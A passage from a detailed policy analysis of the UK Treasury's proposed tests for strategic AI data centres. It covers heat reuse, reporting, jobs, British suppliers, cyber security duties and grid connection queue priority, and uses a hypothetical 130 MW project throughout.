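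Gleiss Lutz expects many sites to use this exemption, because they often lack suitable users for the heat. The exemption is meant particularly for large AI data centres, since places with spare grid capacity often have no heat network. The UK is likely to have the same problem, because ministers want to build where there is power, which could be far from anyone who needs 100 MW of heat.

A written cost-benefit analysis would be a better test than the developer's word. German operators must leave enough space to add heat equipment later without major building work. A UK developer with no current customer for its waste heat could do the same at fairly low cost.

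#### Developers' objections

Two of techUK's objections are strong. First, a company that rents out space cannot be sure how full its building will be, so it cannot promise a fixed amount of heat. Second, data centres produce heat all year, while most people want it in winter, so the operator still has to buy a full cooling system for summer. The heat network also needs a backup boiler in case the computers shut down.

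techUK's third objection is that operators try to produce less waste heat by improving their efficiency, and heat networks could detract from this. That is less convincing. Lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 would remove 10 MW of overhead from the invented project, but its computers would still give off 100 MW.

Money may be the bigger obstacle. Bitkom says German operators are willing to supply their heat at cost but need suitable takers. Even heat that an operator gives away is wasted if nobody else can afford the pipes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the heat requirement could cause practical problems if the government words it carelessly in the draft NPS.

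### What strategic sites should report each year

The Treasury wants strategic data centres to report annually on their energy use, water use, efficiency, emissions, heat reuse and participation in flexibility services, such as cutting demand at busy times. It does not specify the format or deadline, or who would publish and audit the reports.

EU rules are more specific about who has to report. Data centres above 0.5 MW must submit annual figures on things such as efficiency, renewable energy and heat reuse. In evidence to a UK Parliament committee, the researcher Alejandro Gallego-Schmid called such data "basics" that the UK was not collecting. He also wanted to know how much water sites use and when.

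A legal duty to report is not enough by itself, as Germany has found. Its economy ministry published the first national register of data centres in August 2026. Only 319 of an estimated 1,000 sites required to report gave their figures under their own names, and another 166 did so anonymously, according to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an October 2026 article on the news site netzpolitik.org. The article also criticises the quality of the data and calls for checks on it.

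Though patchy, this register showed that just over a third of the sites already met future legal limits on PUE, while another third were above 1.5. Existing sites reused barely 3% of their energy as heat. The UK could not produce a similar comparison from the Covenant's reports unless all operators used the same measurement methods.

An outsider with a strategic site's annual report could check some of it:

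| Subject | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Whether the total is possible for a connection of that size | Where the operator put its meters and what it left out |
| Efficiency | The PUE, if the report gives both totals | Whether the computers did useful work |
| Water | The total, against the water company's records | Use on the hottest days, if the report gives only a yearly figure |
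| Emissions | Whether they are plausible for the electricity and fuel used | How clean the power was hour by hour |
| Heat reuse | The amount sold, if the heat network confirms it | How much more a willing operator could have supplied |
| Flexibility | Whether the site took part, if the scheme's organiser confirms it | Whether it could have cut its demand further |

Residents can realistically check water use by making the same environmental information requests as Foxglove and the Times, though they might get a total for a district instead of a figure for one site.

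An operator can buy certificates from a renewable generator and report that its electricity is 100% green. According to netzpolitik.org, German rules allow this with certificates from Norwegian hydropower, even when the electricity comes from a gas plant. Annual reports should therefore give emissions both with and without certificates.

A company could also easily reveal very little by reporting averages across its sites. Google's data centre in Dublin uses 400,000 litres of water a year, while its highest-consuming site, at Council Bluffs in the US, uses 3.4 billion. An average of the two would be useless to people living near either. The Treasury's wording suggests a report for each strategic site, but it does not rule out a single report for several.

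Timing matters just as much. A site that used 100 million litres of water evenly over a year would need about 274,000 litres a day, while one that used it all on the 50 hottest days would need 2 million litres on each of those days. Both would publish the same annual total, but only the second might worry the water company during a drought.

A council or community group negotiating with a developer could ask it to commit now to reporting a fixed set of figures, without waiting for a government template. The most useful figures would be the site's total energy use, the energy used for computing, water use by month and source, the highest daily water use, and metered heat sales. The group could also ask for an independent engineer to check the meters every year, which would cost very little compared with the electricity bill of a 130 MW data centre.

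## Tests four and five: jobs, British suppliers and security

A data centre that passes the first three tests should place little burden on other people and benefit its neighbours. Under tests four and five, HM Treasury also wants it to provide lasting jobs, buy from British suppliers and make the country more secure. Jobs are the easiest of these to check, because an outsider can count the staff. Buying from British suppliers is difficult because few British firms yet make the equipment that AI data centres use. Much of test five will soon be a legal duty anyway.

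### Lasting jobs and apprenticeships

The Treasury wants "good, well-paid jobs that last beyond construction", along with paid apprenticeships and training places. Developers should recruit locally where possible and invest in colleges and universities, according to the passages ITPro quotes. Where local people cannot fill a role, the developer should pay for training so that more of them can in future. The Treasury does not say how many jobs are enough, what counts as well paid or how close counts as local.

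Any reasonable number of jobs will be small because data centres are highly automated. In a 2025 briefing, Clark calls the number modest for their size and cost. He gives the example of a £10 billion campus at Blyth, Northumberland, which could hold up to ten data centres and should create 400 permanent jobs on site. That is one job for every £25 million, or 40 per data centre if all ten are built.

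At Blyth's ratio of jobs to build cost, the invented project would have about 50 permanent staff for its £1.24 billion. At the Caernarfon developer's promised ratio of 200 jobs for 450 MW, it would have 58. Both methods are crude, but their results are close enough to make 50 to 60 a sensible starting point. A developer who promises several hundred permanent jobs at a site of this size should explain what those staff would do. Even the sixty such sites needed for the government's 6 GW would employ only about 3,000 to 3,500 people in total.

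#### How a claim can mix different kinds of job

Developers and ministers usually quote much larger numbers, because they count other kinds of work too. Construction jobs end once the data centre is built. Supply-chain jobs are at other companies, such as cable manufacturers, and may be anywhere in the country. Some claims also include jobs that a data centre "supports", which can mean almost any work that depends on computing.

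Suppose the invented project's developer expects the following:

| Kind of job | People | How long it lasts | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 900 at the peak, 600 on average | 2 years | 1,200 |
| Supply chain | 300 | 2 years | 600 |
| Permanent, on site | 55 | 25 years | 1,375 |

The developer could truthfully announce a project "creating 1,255 jobs", although only 55 of them (4%) would exist in year three. Counting years of work instead of jobs is fairer to both sides, and it puts the permanent jobs at 43% of the total. The construction work is also worth having, especially if local firms win it.

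In a September 2024 press release, for example, the UK government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, saying it would directly create more than 700 local jobs and "support" 13,740 data and tech jobs nationwide. The second figure is about twenty times the first, and very few of the people it counts would ever visit the site. The 700 may well include construction workers, because it works out at one job for every £5.4 million, nearly five times as many jobs per pound as at Blyth.

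The job claims for AI Growth Zones raise the same doubt. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, reports £28.2 billion of planned investment and 15,000 expected jobs. At Blyth's rate of jobs per pound invested, that would create about 1,100 permanent jobs on site. The other 13,900 could still be real, but a council should find out where they would be and how long they would last before planning housing or college courses around them.

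Large clusters may do better on jobs than single sites. Slough has one of the biggest concentrations of data centres in the world, and Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place* says the cluster supports around 14,000 jobs. Specialist contractors can find enough work where there are dozens of buildings to maintain. A lone data centre beside a village is less likely to attract them.

#### Jobs that a data centre displaces

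A fair count would also subtract the jobs that data centres displace. At Southall, the freight company that had to make way for a data centre may have to move again, this time out of west London. Its owner told Computer Weekly that most of his staff would leave if it did. Ealing Council warned in 2022 that strong demand for industrial space could displace small businesses, though film studios were also adding to that demand. A derelict site such as the Caernarfon factory has few jobs to lose, so 200 new ones there might be worth more than 200 on a busy industrial estate.

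#### Apprenticeships at a site with few staff

With 55 permanent staff, the invented project could probably train five or six apprentices at a time, so keeping a promise of forty apprentices by 2031 would depend mostly on the construction contractors. But an electrician's apprenticeship often takes about four years, and construction might take two. The developer could solve this by paying a college or a group of local employers to keep the apprentices on after the contractors leave.

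Whoever checks the jobs part of test four should ask how many jobs there are in each group, who the employer is, where the work is, how long it lasts and what it pays. Local median pay would be a reasonable benchmark for "well-paid". The developer can then report the same details every year, alongside its energy and water use.

### British suppliers and AI hardware

The Treasury also wants data centres to "prioritise UK suppliers and technologies" and make a "meaningful contribution" to developing and deploying British AI hardware. A British builder or cable manufacturer could easily count as a UK supplier, but the request on AI hardware is harder to meet.

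The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published in June 2026, describes what British companies can offer. Several are working on inference, which means running a trained AI model.

| Company | What it makes | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Processor designs, and now a processor of its own | Its designs are already in many leading AI chips |
| Fractile | Chips, software and systems for inference | Raised £165 million in May 2026 and is expanding its engineering team |
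| Lumai | Processors that calculate with light instead of electrons | In development |
| Oriole Networks | Optical networks that link chips together | Testing with the US chip company AMD, with a wider rollout due in 2027 |
| Callosum | Systems for running AI models across different types of chip | In development, with money from the government's Sovereign AI Fund |

Apart from Arm, these are young companies. At the density planned for Loughton, the invented project would need about 46,000 AI chips, and none of the start-ups appears close to supplying that many. A British-designed chip might also be made abroad, because the most advanced factories are overseas. Small firms struggle to get access to those factories.

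Arm creates the opposite problem because its designs are in so many AI chips. A developer could fill a data centre with American processors and argue that it had deployed British technology. If the government accepts that argument, almost every AI data centre will pass the test without the developer changing what it buys.

#### What share of the cost is at stake

The computing equipment probably costs about as much as the building, or more. Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt looks too low to include the chips. Nscale's plan for Loughton was £2 billion for 50 MW, or £40 million per megawatt, falling to £22 million if the money also covered the expansion to 90 MW. Levy points out in *Untimely Atlanticism*, an opinion piece in the magazine Chartist, that those megawatts exclude cooling. So at Loughton's rates, the invented project, with 100 MW of computing equipment, would cost between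 £2.2 billion and £4 billion in total. Subtracting £1.24 billion for the building and its electrical and cooling systems leaves between £1 billion and £2.8 billion for the computing equipment, or roughly 45% to 70% of the total. This is a rough estimate from one project's announced price, but it shows that a developer who buys only British steel and concrete leaves out about half the budget.

Even a small share of that budget would be worth a lot to British firms. If the invented project spent £2 billion on computing equipment and bought 1% of it from them, they would receive £20 million. Sixty such sites would bring them £1.2 billion, three times the £400 million the government has set aside to buy specialised chips for a public supercomputer.

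However, the company that signs the Covenant may not be the one that buys the chips. A co-location developer's tenants bring their own servers, so the developer cannot promise that Microsoft or Google will choose a British processor. It could instead offer British firms space and, for example, 1 MW of power to test their equipment on real workloads. The government considers access to such testing one of the main things these firms lack, and is spending at least £20 million to expand a national laboratory for it.

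Servers last only three to eight years, according to POST, so a data centre that opens with American chips in 2029 will probably replace them in the 2030s. A developer that runs its own computers could commit to testing British hardware when the centre opens, and to buying more at the first replacement if the hardware meets agreed targets for speed and power use. This would be more believable than a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet.

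The training money could also count towards both skills and British hardware if a developer spent it on chip design places at a nearby university. The government expects the UK semiconductor industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030, with the worst gap in chip design. However, these places would do little for a resident who wants a job at the site.

#### Whether trade and subsidy rules allow it

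A firm quota for British equipment could break international trade rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on investment measures bars governments from making companies buy domestic goods. The ban covers conditions that companies accept to gain an advantage, as well as legal requirements. A faster grid connection looks very much like such an advantage, so arguing that the Covenant is voluntary would be a weak defence.

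There is a narrow exception for essential security interests, but the government would find it hard to apply it to ordinary cables and transformers. Different rules apply when the government buys equipment for its own use, as with the £400 million of chips, and these give it more room to help British firms than it has when telling private developers what to buy.

The UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 also bans subsidies that depend on using British goods or services instead of imports. A higher place in the connections queue may not be a subsidy, because the government hands over no money. A discount on electricity in an AI Growth Zone is much closer to one, and the government would take a bigger legal risk if it made the discount depend on buying British.

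The Treasury's loose wording may therefore be deliberate, or at least convenient. "Prioritise" could mean giving British firms early notice of contracts and a fair chance to bid, while a "contribution" could mean funding research or hosting a trial. These readings would carry much less legal risk than requiring 10% of chips to be British, but they would also make the test difficult to fail. Until the government publishes guidance, a developer should keep a record of which British firms it approached, what they offered and why it chose someone else.

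### What test five asks for

Under test five, the Treasury wants critical services and national priorities to have "secure, resilient UK access to compute". The Legal 500 and ITPro between them list the duties:

- provide secure computing for the NHS and other public services;
- meet cyber security standards above the minimum, and keep up as they change;
- share information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security;
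- plan with suppliers for foreseeable disruption;
- take part in government exercises that test how to put essential services first.

Data centres have been critical national infrastructure since September 2024. That status gives operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and a dedicated team of officials who watch for threats. But as of March 2026, operators faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience, according to the UK government's *Data centres* (2026), a policy paper on the law that would introduce some.

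#### The duties that are about to become law

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover any data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs it only for its own use. The invented project's load is a hundred times the main threshold. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* still described the measure as a Bill in early November, when it was near the end of its passage through Parliament. The data centre duties will start only once ministers make further regulations.

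Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them. An operator would have to register, take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and limit the damage from any incident. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that it would also have to tell Ofcom and the NCSC about a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. It would have to report even a failed attack if the attack could have had a significant impact. The operator would then have to warn affected customers as soon as reasonably practicable.

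| Duty in test five | What the Bill would require | What the Covenant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for public services | Nothing | The whole duty |
| Higher cyber standards | Appropriate and proportionate measures | A higher standard, not yet defined |
| Sharing information | Incident reports, registration details and answers to Ofcom's questions | Perhaps regular sharing when nothing has gone wrong |
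| Plans for disruption | Measures to prevent incidents and keep the service running | Joint planning with suppliers |
| Exercises on essential services | No specific duty | The whole duty |

The overlap helps with enforcement. The most serious breaches of the Bill could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, while the Treasury has set no penalty for breaking a promise under the Covenant. The overlap also means that a strategic data centre should get little credit for promises the law will soon require every large competitor to keep.

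"Above-baseline" standards are hard to assess before Ofcom has a baseline. The best available substitute is the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which operators of essential services use to judge their own defences. A developer could say which level of the framework it will reach, then pay an independent assessor to confirm that it has done so.

#### Other rules on the way

In August, the government also floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. If the ban became law and covered data centres, developers could not buy some foreign equipment, whatever its price. That would be a much stronger measure than asking them to favour British equipment.

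In October the government tabled an amendment on cyber incidents that involve AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also plans to share information internationally only with European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US. This might reassure operators who worry about who will see their incident reports.

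On 3 December, the government announced plans to ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms to hackers. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* mentions power stations and transport hubs but not data centres. The ban would probably apply to data centres too, since they are also classed as critical national infrastructure. An operator that cannot pay to unlock its systems needs working backups, so it makes sense to include a ransomware attack in the disruption plan now.

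#### Plans and exercises in practice

A failure in July 2022 shows why the Treasury wants plans for disruption. Two separate data centres serving the same NHS trust failed during a heatwave, and most of the clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down. The second data centre could not act as a backup because the heat had stopped it too. The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. A good plan for the invented project should therefore name a backup site that does not share the project's weather, substation or water supply.

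Exercises on prioritising essential services raise the harder question of which computers to switch off when power is short. If a fault halved the power available to the invented project's computers, the operator would have to switch off 50 MW. It would presumably want to keep a hospital's scan-reading system running and switch off a video generator. But an operator that rents out space may not know what its tenants' servers are doing, and a tenant who loses power can claim compensation unless the contract allows for the cut. The operator therefore needs to write an order of priority into every lease before an emergency happens.

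A developer also cannot make the NHS use its building. Public bodies have to buy computing through a fair competition, and they may prefer another supplier. A developer can honestly promise only to reserve some capacity, bid for public contracts and state a maximum price. Officials could check a commitment to reserve 5 MW of the hypothetical project's 100 MW for three years. They would also have to decide what happens if no public body wants that capacity, since an operator will not leave 5 MW of expensive chips idle for long.

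### Does Britain need AI computing on its own soil?

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that test five is more the government's reason for wanting data centres than a test. If a data centre makes the country safer just by being in Britain, every data centre in Britain passes. So the value of the test depends on which dangers a British location protects against.

#### The government's case

The Treasury argues that Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas" once hospitals, the armed forces and other essential services depend on AI. Domestic sites would make those services more resilient and give Britain more options if computing power runs short worldwide, as well as secure access to AI models and some say in how AI develops. In his Budget speech, Chancellor John Healey said he wants to keep sensitive data held by public services and the armed forces in Britain,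 according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*.

#### The objection

Much of what goes into a British data centre comes from abroad. According to CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, the country has 348 live sites and 117 operators, but the ten largest groups hold around three-fifths of the capacity, and global companies are prominent among the owners. Levy complains that the sites in last year's UK-US technology deal will be "stuffed full of US-manufactured computers", with most of the profits going back to the US. He also thinks AI may have no real value, which is much harder to defend, but his point about ownership does not depend on it.

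Foreign ownership matters because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities order a US company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The UK cannot prevent this just by requiring the data to be kept in Britain. Foreign supply matters too, because the US government already decides which countries can buy the most advanced American chips.

The effect differs from one danger to another:

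| What might go wrong | How far a British site helps | What a foreign owner or foreign chips change |
|---|---|---|
| An undersea cable or an overseas data centre fails | A lot | Little, if the site can run without control systems abroad |
| The world runs short of computing | A lot, if British users have a right to some of the capacity | The owner may serve bigger customers elsewhere first |
| A foreign government demands data | Not much | The owner may have to obey |
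| A foreign government stops chip exports | For a few years, while the installed chips last | The site cannot expand or replace its chips |
| A foreign company withdraws its AI model | Only if the site can run another one | A British operator would have the same problem |
| A heatwave or power cut hits Britain | Not at all, unless the backup is somewhere unaffected | Nothing |

London holds more data centre capacity than the rest of Great Britain combined, so another site there would add less resilience than a similar site in Scotland or the North East.

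#### The reply

In its hardware plan, the government says it wants Britain to be strong enough in a few areas, such as chip design, that other countries need it as well. It says it will not "seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". This approach is realistic for a country with Arm, but it would take years to work, and no start-up in the plan yet gives ministers much to bargain with.

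British ministers have power over a data centre in Britain, whoever owns it. Under the Bill, they could direct an operator to act against a national security risk, and Mondaq notes that such a direction would take precedence over other legal requirements. They could not issue one for a data centre in Virginia. An American owner might then face contradictory orders from the British and US governments, but British ministers would still have some influence over the site.

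Customers can also protect themselves by encrypting their data. If a hospital encrypts its records and keeps the keys, the data centre has much less readable data to give a foreign court. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because the computer normally has to decrypt the data to use it. For the most sensitive work, the government could insist on a British operator with no foreign parent, but it would then have far fewer companies to choose from.

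In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy for dealing with reliance on foreign technology, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. Ministers may have a plan, but the vote leaves them free to keep it unpublished.

On balance, the case for some domestic AI computing is good. The case for all 6 GW is much weaker, because the Treasury has not said how much of that hospitals, the armed forces and other essential services would use. A 100 MW site leased entirely to one American company serving customers abroad would count towards the target but do almost nothing for the NHS in a crisis. A right to use part of the site in an emergency, written into the leases and rehearsed every year, would do more for national security than locating the site in Britain.

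## Moving up the queue for a grid connection

The government plans to help strategic projects get an earlier grid connection in five ways. It would give them capacity from projects that leave the connections queue, reserve future capacity for them, rank them above other projects that are ready, look for spare capacity on the existing network, and perhaps transfer contracts that other data centres hold. None of these measures involves building new power lines, so a strategic project can connect sooner only if another project leaves or waits, or if capacity would otherwise go unused.

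### From application to energisation

A large user can connect to the high-voltage transmission network or to a local distribution network. For a 130 MW transmission connection like the invented project's, the process has six steps:

1. **Apply to NESO.** NESO closed the transmission queue to new applications at the end of June 2025 so that it could reorder it. In future it will take applications in windows, probably twice a year.
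2. **Show that the project is ready.** The usual proof is control of the land. Ashworth (2025), in *Securing Data Centre Power*, lists a freehold, a lease of at least 20 years or an option to buy that lasts three years or more. A project with this evidence passes Gate 2. One without it goes into Gate 1 and gets only an indicative date, which binds nobody.
3. **Get a place and a date.** NESO considers the applications for each area together, puts them in order and works out how many can connect before the network needs reinforcing. The offer gives a location, a capacity and a date.
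4. **Accept the offer.** The developer puts up security for the connection works and, if Ofgem adopts it, the Commitment Fee.
5. **Build.** The network company builds its equipment while the developer builds the data centre and passes its milestones.
6. **Energise.** The network company switches the connection on.

Most of the waiting comes between steps four and six. techUK says data centres wait up to eight years, and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) told IT Pro that some major investors have waited up to 15 years (*UK government to prioritize data center grid access*).

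### Why the queue tripled in seven months

Developers' contracts for new demand rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem figures in Computer Weekly's *UK government reforms could see datacentres jump grid connection queue*. Nearly all the growth was on the transmission network. According to DESNZ, the transmission queue grew by 460% in six months to 96 GW in June, which implies it started at about 17 GW. The distribution queue was only 29 GW in June.

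The AI boom made developers want connections, but speculation, which the Commitment Fee is meant to deter, helped push their requests to almost three times Great Britain's peak demand. National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* compares a cheap place in the queue to a free call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right to buy something later.

NESO's recent reforms did not solve this. They pushed more than 300 GW of surplus power stations and batteries down the queue, because those projects now have to be both ready and needed under the government's clean power plan. For projects that use electricity, the only requirement is to be ready. When NESO confirmed the reordered queue on 8 December 2025, it still contained 99 GW of transmission demand.

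About 140 data centres, totalling 50 GW, answered a NESO survey, and 71 of them, totalling around 20 GW, had made a financial commitment. The other 30 GW is the most likely source of capacity for strategic projects. But even the committed 20 GW is more than twice the 7.8 GW of connections needed to meet the government's 6 GW target, so ministers would still have to choose between real projects if the speculative ones were removed.

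### The powers in the 2025 Act

Until now, NESO has had no way to prioritise a data centre on the grounds that ministers consider it important. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, lets the government change that.

| Section | What it allows | Who can use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Rewriting the licences, industry codes and methods that govern connections | Energy secretary or Ofgem | Limited period |
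| 17 | Ordering NESO and network companies to change agreements with individual customers | Energy secretary or Ofgem | Limited period |
| 18 | Designating a plan that NESO and network companies must "have regard to" | Energy secretary | Permanent |

Section 14 mainly saves time, because the industry normally proposes changes to its own codes and a large change can take years. Section 17 is more intrusive because it applies to contracts developers have already signed. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) notes that these powers also extend to local network companies. Ministers and Ofgem can use either section only to improve how the connections process works, though Parliament said this can include changing the order in which projects connect.

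Section 18 only requires a company to have regard to a plan, which means the company must consider it but can still decide against it. DESNZ therefore also intends to use section 14 to change NESO's own rules so that NESO must treat the government's chosen projects as priorities. A ministerial direction would have to arrive before the application window closes, so a project that ministers choose a week late could be delayed by six months.

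### Capacity from projects that leave

When a project drops out, NESO normally offers its capacity to the next suitable project at the same point on the network. Under the new rules, it would offer the capacity to a strategic project first.

DESNZ gives the example of a strategic 200 MW AI data centre with a connection date of 2033. Two other data centres are ahead of it at the same substation, one of 200 MW due in 2029 and one of 100 MW due in 2031. The 2029 project drops out. Under the old rules, NESO would offer the freed capacity to the 100 MW project, and the strategic project would get half its power in 2031 and the rest in 2033. Under the new rules, the strategic project gets all 200 MW in 2029.

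DESNZ adds that the 100 MW project "can still connect in 2031". That is true, but the project can no longer move forward as it could have under the old rules. Because its developer loses a chance to connect earlier rather than a contracted date, the loss will be hard to prove and probably impossible to claim for.

A strategic project can move up the queue this way only if it is near the capacity that becomes free and of a similar kind to the project that left. The substation also needs a suitable bay, the set of switches and other equipment that connects one customer, and the network company has to be able to bring its own construction forward. DESNZ says that priority does not guarantee an earlier date.

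The Commitment Fee may, however, give speculators a strong reason to leave the queue in the months before NESO's mid-2027 window. Developers can avoid the fee by leaving before it takes effect, and Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres* says that Ofgem, if it moves quickly, could introduce the fee by the end of 2026.

### Reserving capacity for a project that is not ready

The government also wants to hold future capacity for projects that could not yet pass Gate 2. The Connections Response, quoted by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, confirms that the government will be able to do this either for a named project or without specifying one.

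DESNZ gives the example of an area where the government wants an AI Growth Zone and the network could supply 500 MW in 2034. A developer is interested but has not bought the land. NESO reserves a connection point and a place in the queue, as if an unnamed project had already applied and passed Gate 2, so the network company can start on the works. In 2028 the developer buys the land, applies, and takes over the connection agreement with all its liabilities.

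Until then, NESO provides the financial security for the works. In DESNZ's example, a developer comes forward. If none did, electricity users would presumably pay for the unused equipment, because NESO recovers its costs through charges on them. Test one requires data centres to prevent this. The 500 MW would also have been unavailable to anyone else in the meantime.

A reservation is most useful for connections in the 2030s. It does little to help meet the 2030 target, because a project that still has no land in 2027 is unlikely to be running by 2030.

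### Ranking strategic projects first

NESO has to put each batch of new applications in order even when no project drops out. It does this partly by when each developer secured its land, but a strategic project that is ready would go to the top of its batch.

The effect can be large where the network is nearly full. In a hypothetical example from DESNZ, seven projects want power in the same area by 2033, but the network can take only three until reinforcement finishes in 2038. A green steel plant is fifth by date of land rights, so it would connect in 2038. If it is treated as a strategic project, it moves to first place and connects in 2033.

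DESNZ does not mention the project that was third. It is now fourth, so it has to wait for the reinforcement and connects five years later than it would have done. Changing the order of the queue adds no capacity, so the plant connects five years earlier only because this project is delayed.

Priority can also last beyond the window. In another of DESNZ's examples, a port that needs 50 MW by 2036 gets an offer for 2040, then applies again as a strategic project and waits at the front of the queue. When a 60 MW data centre with a 2036 date drops out, the port gets the capacity it needs. Other projects will therefore sometimes overtake data centres.

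### Finding spare capacity before 2030

The fourth measure is the vaguest. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes it as identifying "pockets of spare capacity" on both the transmission and distribution networks and allocating them to strategic projects.

Some of this capacity may be at data centres that already have power. Ashworth points out that a site with a 100 MW connection may use only 80 MW, for instance because some servers are idle or the designers left a large safety margin. No other project can use the remaining 20 MW. Seven such sites would have enough spare capacity for the invented project, but they would all have to be on the same part of the network. Their operators may also want to keep the capacity they paid for so that they can grow. It is unclear whether the government would take it from them.

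A more promising source is capacity that the network lacks for only a few hours a year. DESNZ describes three alternatives to a normal connection:

- A **non-firm** connection lets the network company cut the supply when the network is under strain.
- A **ramped** connection starts small and grows. The invented project might get 50 MW in 2029 and the other 80 MW in 2033.
- A **profiled** connection follows an agreed daily or seasonal pattern.

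In March DESNZ was also considering whether to require very large users, such as data centres, to provide a minimum amount of flexibility. If it does, a developer that volunteers flexibility now will be giving up less than it seems, because it would have had to provide some of it anyway.

Developers may also be able to save time by building more of the connection themselves. At present they can broadly do this only within 2 km of the transmission network. Ofgem proposed in October to remove that limit and expects to decide in early 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Speeding Up UK Grid Connections* (2026) reports industry estimates that this could save one to two years and around 20% of the cost where the wider network needs no reinforcement. Ofgem accepts that for many projects the connection date will still depend on work on the wider network.

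### Transferring another data centre's contract

The government published the Covenant and the Connections Response on the same day, but it sounds more certain about transfers in the Covenant. There, according to The Legal 500's comparison of the two, it says that where it needs to go further, it will use the 2025 Act to help transfer pre-2030 data centre connection contracts to strategic projects. In the Connections Response, it says only that it is considering such transfers for strategic AI developments that need power before 2030, provided this can be done "without affecting network design or other demand customers".

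The more cautious wording is safer for a developer to rely on, because its conditions are strict. To leave the network design unchanged, the strategic project would probably have to connect at or very near the same substation and take no more power than the original project. A 2029 contract fifty miles away would be useless to the hypothetical project.

Neither document explains whether the present holder would have to agree or whether anyone would compensate it. "Facilitate" could mean only that the government removes obstacles to a sale that both sides want. Ashworth says the pause in applications had already led some developers to consider acquiring existing agreements, so there would be willing buyers. But "facilitate" could also mean a forced transfer. Section 17 seems the most likely power for that, since it covers individual agreements. A holder could reply that a power to change the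 terms of a contract does not extend to giving the contract to a competitor.

#### What a contract holder could lose

Suppose a company paid £60 million for a site with a 130 MW connection due in 2029, and the land would have cost £20 million without the connection. A bank lent the company £36 million, or 60% of the price. If the government transferred the connection without compensation, the bank would have a £36 million loan secured on land worth £20 million. The bank might treat this as a default and demand its money back. Any customer that had signed up for 2029 could also try to cancel.

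The company might lose its Commitment Fee of at least £30.9 million. The final rules would need an exemption for forced transfers, because it would be absurd to charge the fee to a company that wanted to keep its contract.

The Legal 500 advises buyers and lenders to examine whether a pre-2030 contract can be transferred, whether the lender must consent, how much of the price depends on the connection, and what remedies they have if the project's priority changes. It also raises the question of whether sites connected to local networks are at risk. A lender could require the borrower to report any approach from the government and to use any compensation to repay the loan first. The contract holder's best protection may be to seek strategic status for its own project.

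#### The choice between buying contracts and taking them

Each approach has a serious drawback. If transfers are voluntary, a speculator who got a contract cheaply can set its own price, and the strategic developer's payment rewards the behaviour Ofgem wants to stop. If the government can take contracts without compensation, lenders will worry about every pre-2030 site, including those ministers want built.

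A reasonable compromise would be to pay holders what they have spent, but nothing for the scarcity of the connection. A serious developer would recover its costs and a speculator would make no profit. But the company in the example would still lose heavily, because it paid somebody else £40 million for that scarcity.

DESNZ also asked in March whether auctions could help to allocate capacity. An auction would show what a connection is worth, and the proceeds would go to the public, but a large cloud company could outbid almost any port or factory.

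### Two paths for the 130 MW project

Suppose the invented project starts with a connection date of 2034. Its developer finds a sponsor, and ministers choose it as a strategic project before the mid-2027 window closes.

In the successful case, a 150 MW data centre at the same substation has a 2029 connection date but no customer. Its owner leaves the queue early in 2027 to avoid the Commitment Fee. NESO reserves the capacity instead of offering it to the next project in line, and the network company confirms that the bay is suitable. The developer applies again in the window, accepts an offer for 2029 and puts up its security. Construction takes two years, and the site opens on schedule in 2029, five years before its original connection date. The remaining 20 MW goes to another project.

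In the failed case, the developer does everything just as well, but the project that leaves the queue is forty miles away. The local network cannot take another large customer until a new line opens in 2034. NESO puts the developer's project first in its batch, but nobody in the batch can connect before the line is finished. A search for spare capacity finds 30 MW, enough to run about 23 MW of computing equipment. The owner of a nearby 2029 contract refuses to sell, and the government is still deciding whether it can force a sale.

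This developer can take the 30 MW and expand in 2034, look for another site, or ask for temporary generation if ministers consider the project exceptional enough. Before agreeing to an expensive Local Benefit Plan, it should ask the network company what is holding up the connection. If the cause is a line that has not been built, strategic status may be worth very little.

### Who waits longer

DESNZ says that released capacity, which would once have gone to the next project in the queue, may now go to a more important one further back. It accepts that projects without priority may face delays, but it has not estimated the cost.

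Other data centres have the most to lose, since they need the same large connections in the same places. An AI project could overtake a bank's data centre or a co-location site for small businesses, even one that is ready to build.

Factories could gain or lose. A steelworks or a port can qualify as strategic itself, but a food factory that needs 10 MW to replace its gas boilers may struggle to find a sponsor.

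The effect on housing is harder to judge. New estates usually connect to local networks, where the priority rules DESNZ drafted in March do not yet apply, but those networks take their power from the same transmission substations as large data centres. An estate behind a strategic data centre in the queue at a full substation could therefore wait years for the next reinforcement, even though it requests very little power. If each home draws 2 kW at peak, 130 MW could supply 65,000 homes.

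These losses could be smaller than the gains from a shorter queue. If 30 GW of speculative data centres left and strategic projects took 7.8 GW of the space, more than 20 GW would remain for everyone else. But a builder could still lose out in a town where a strategic project has arrived and nobody has left the queue.

#### What respondents wanted

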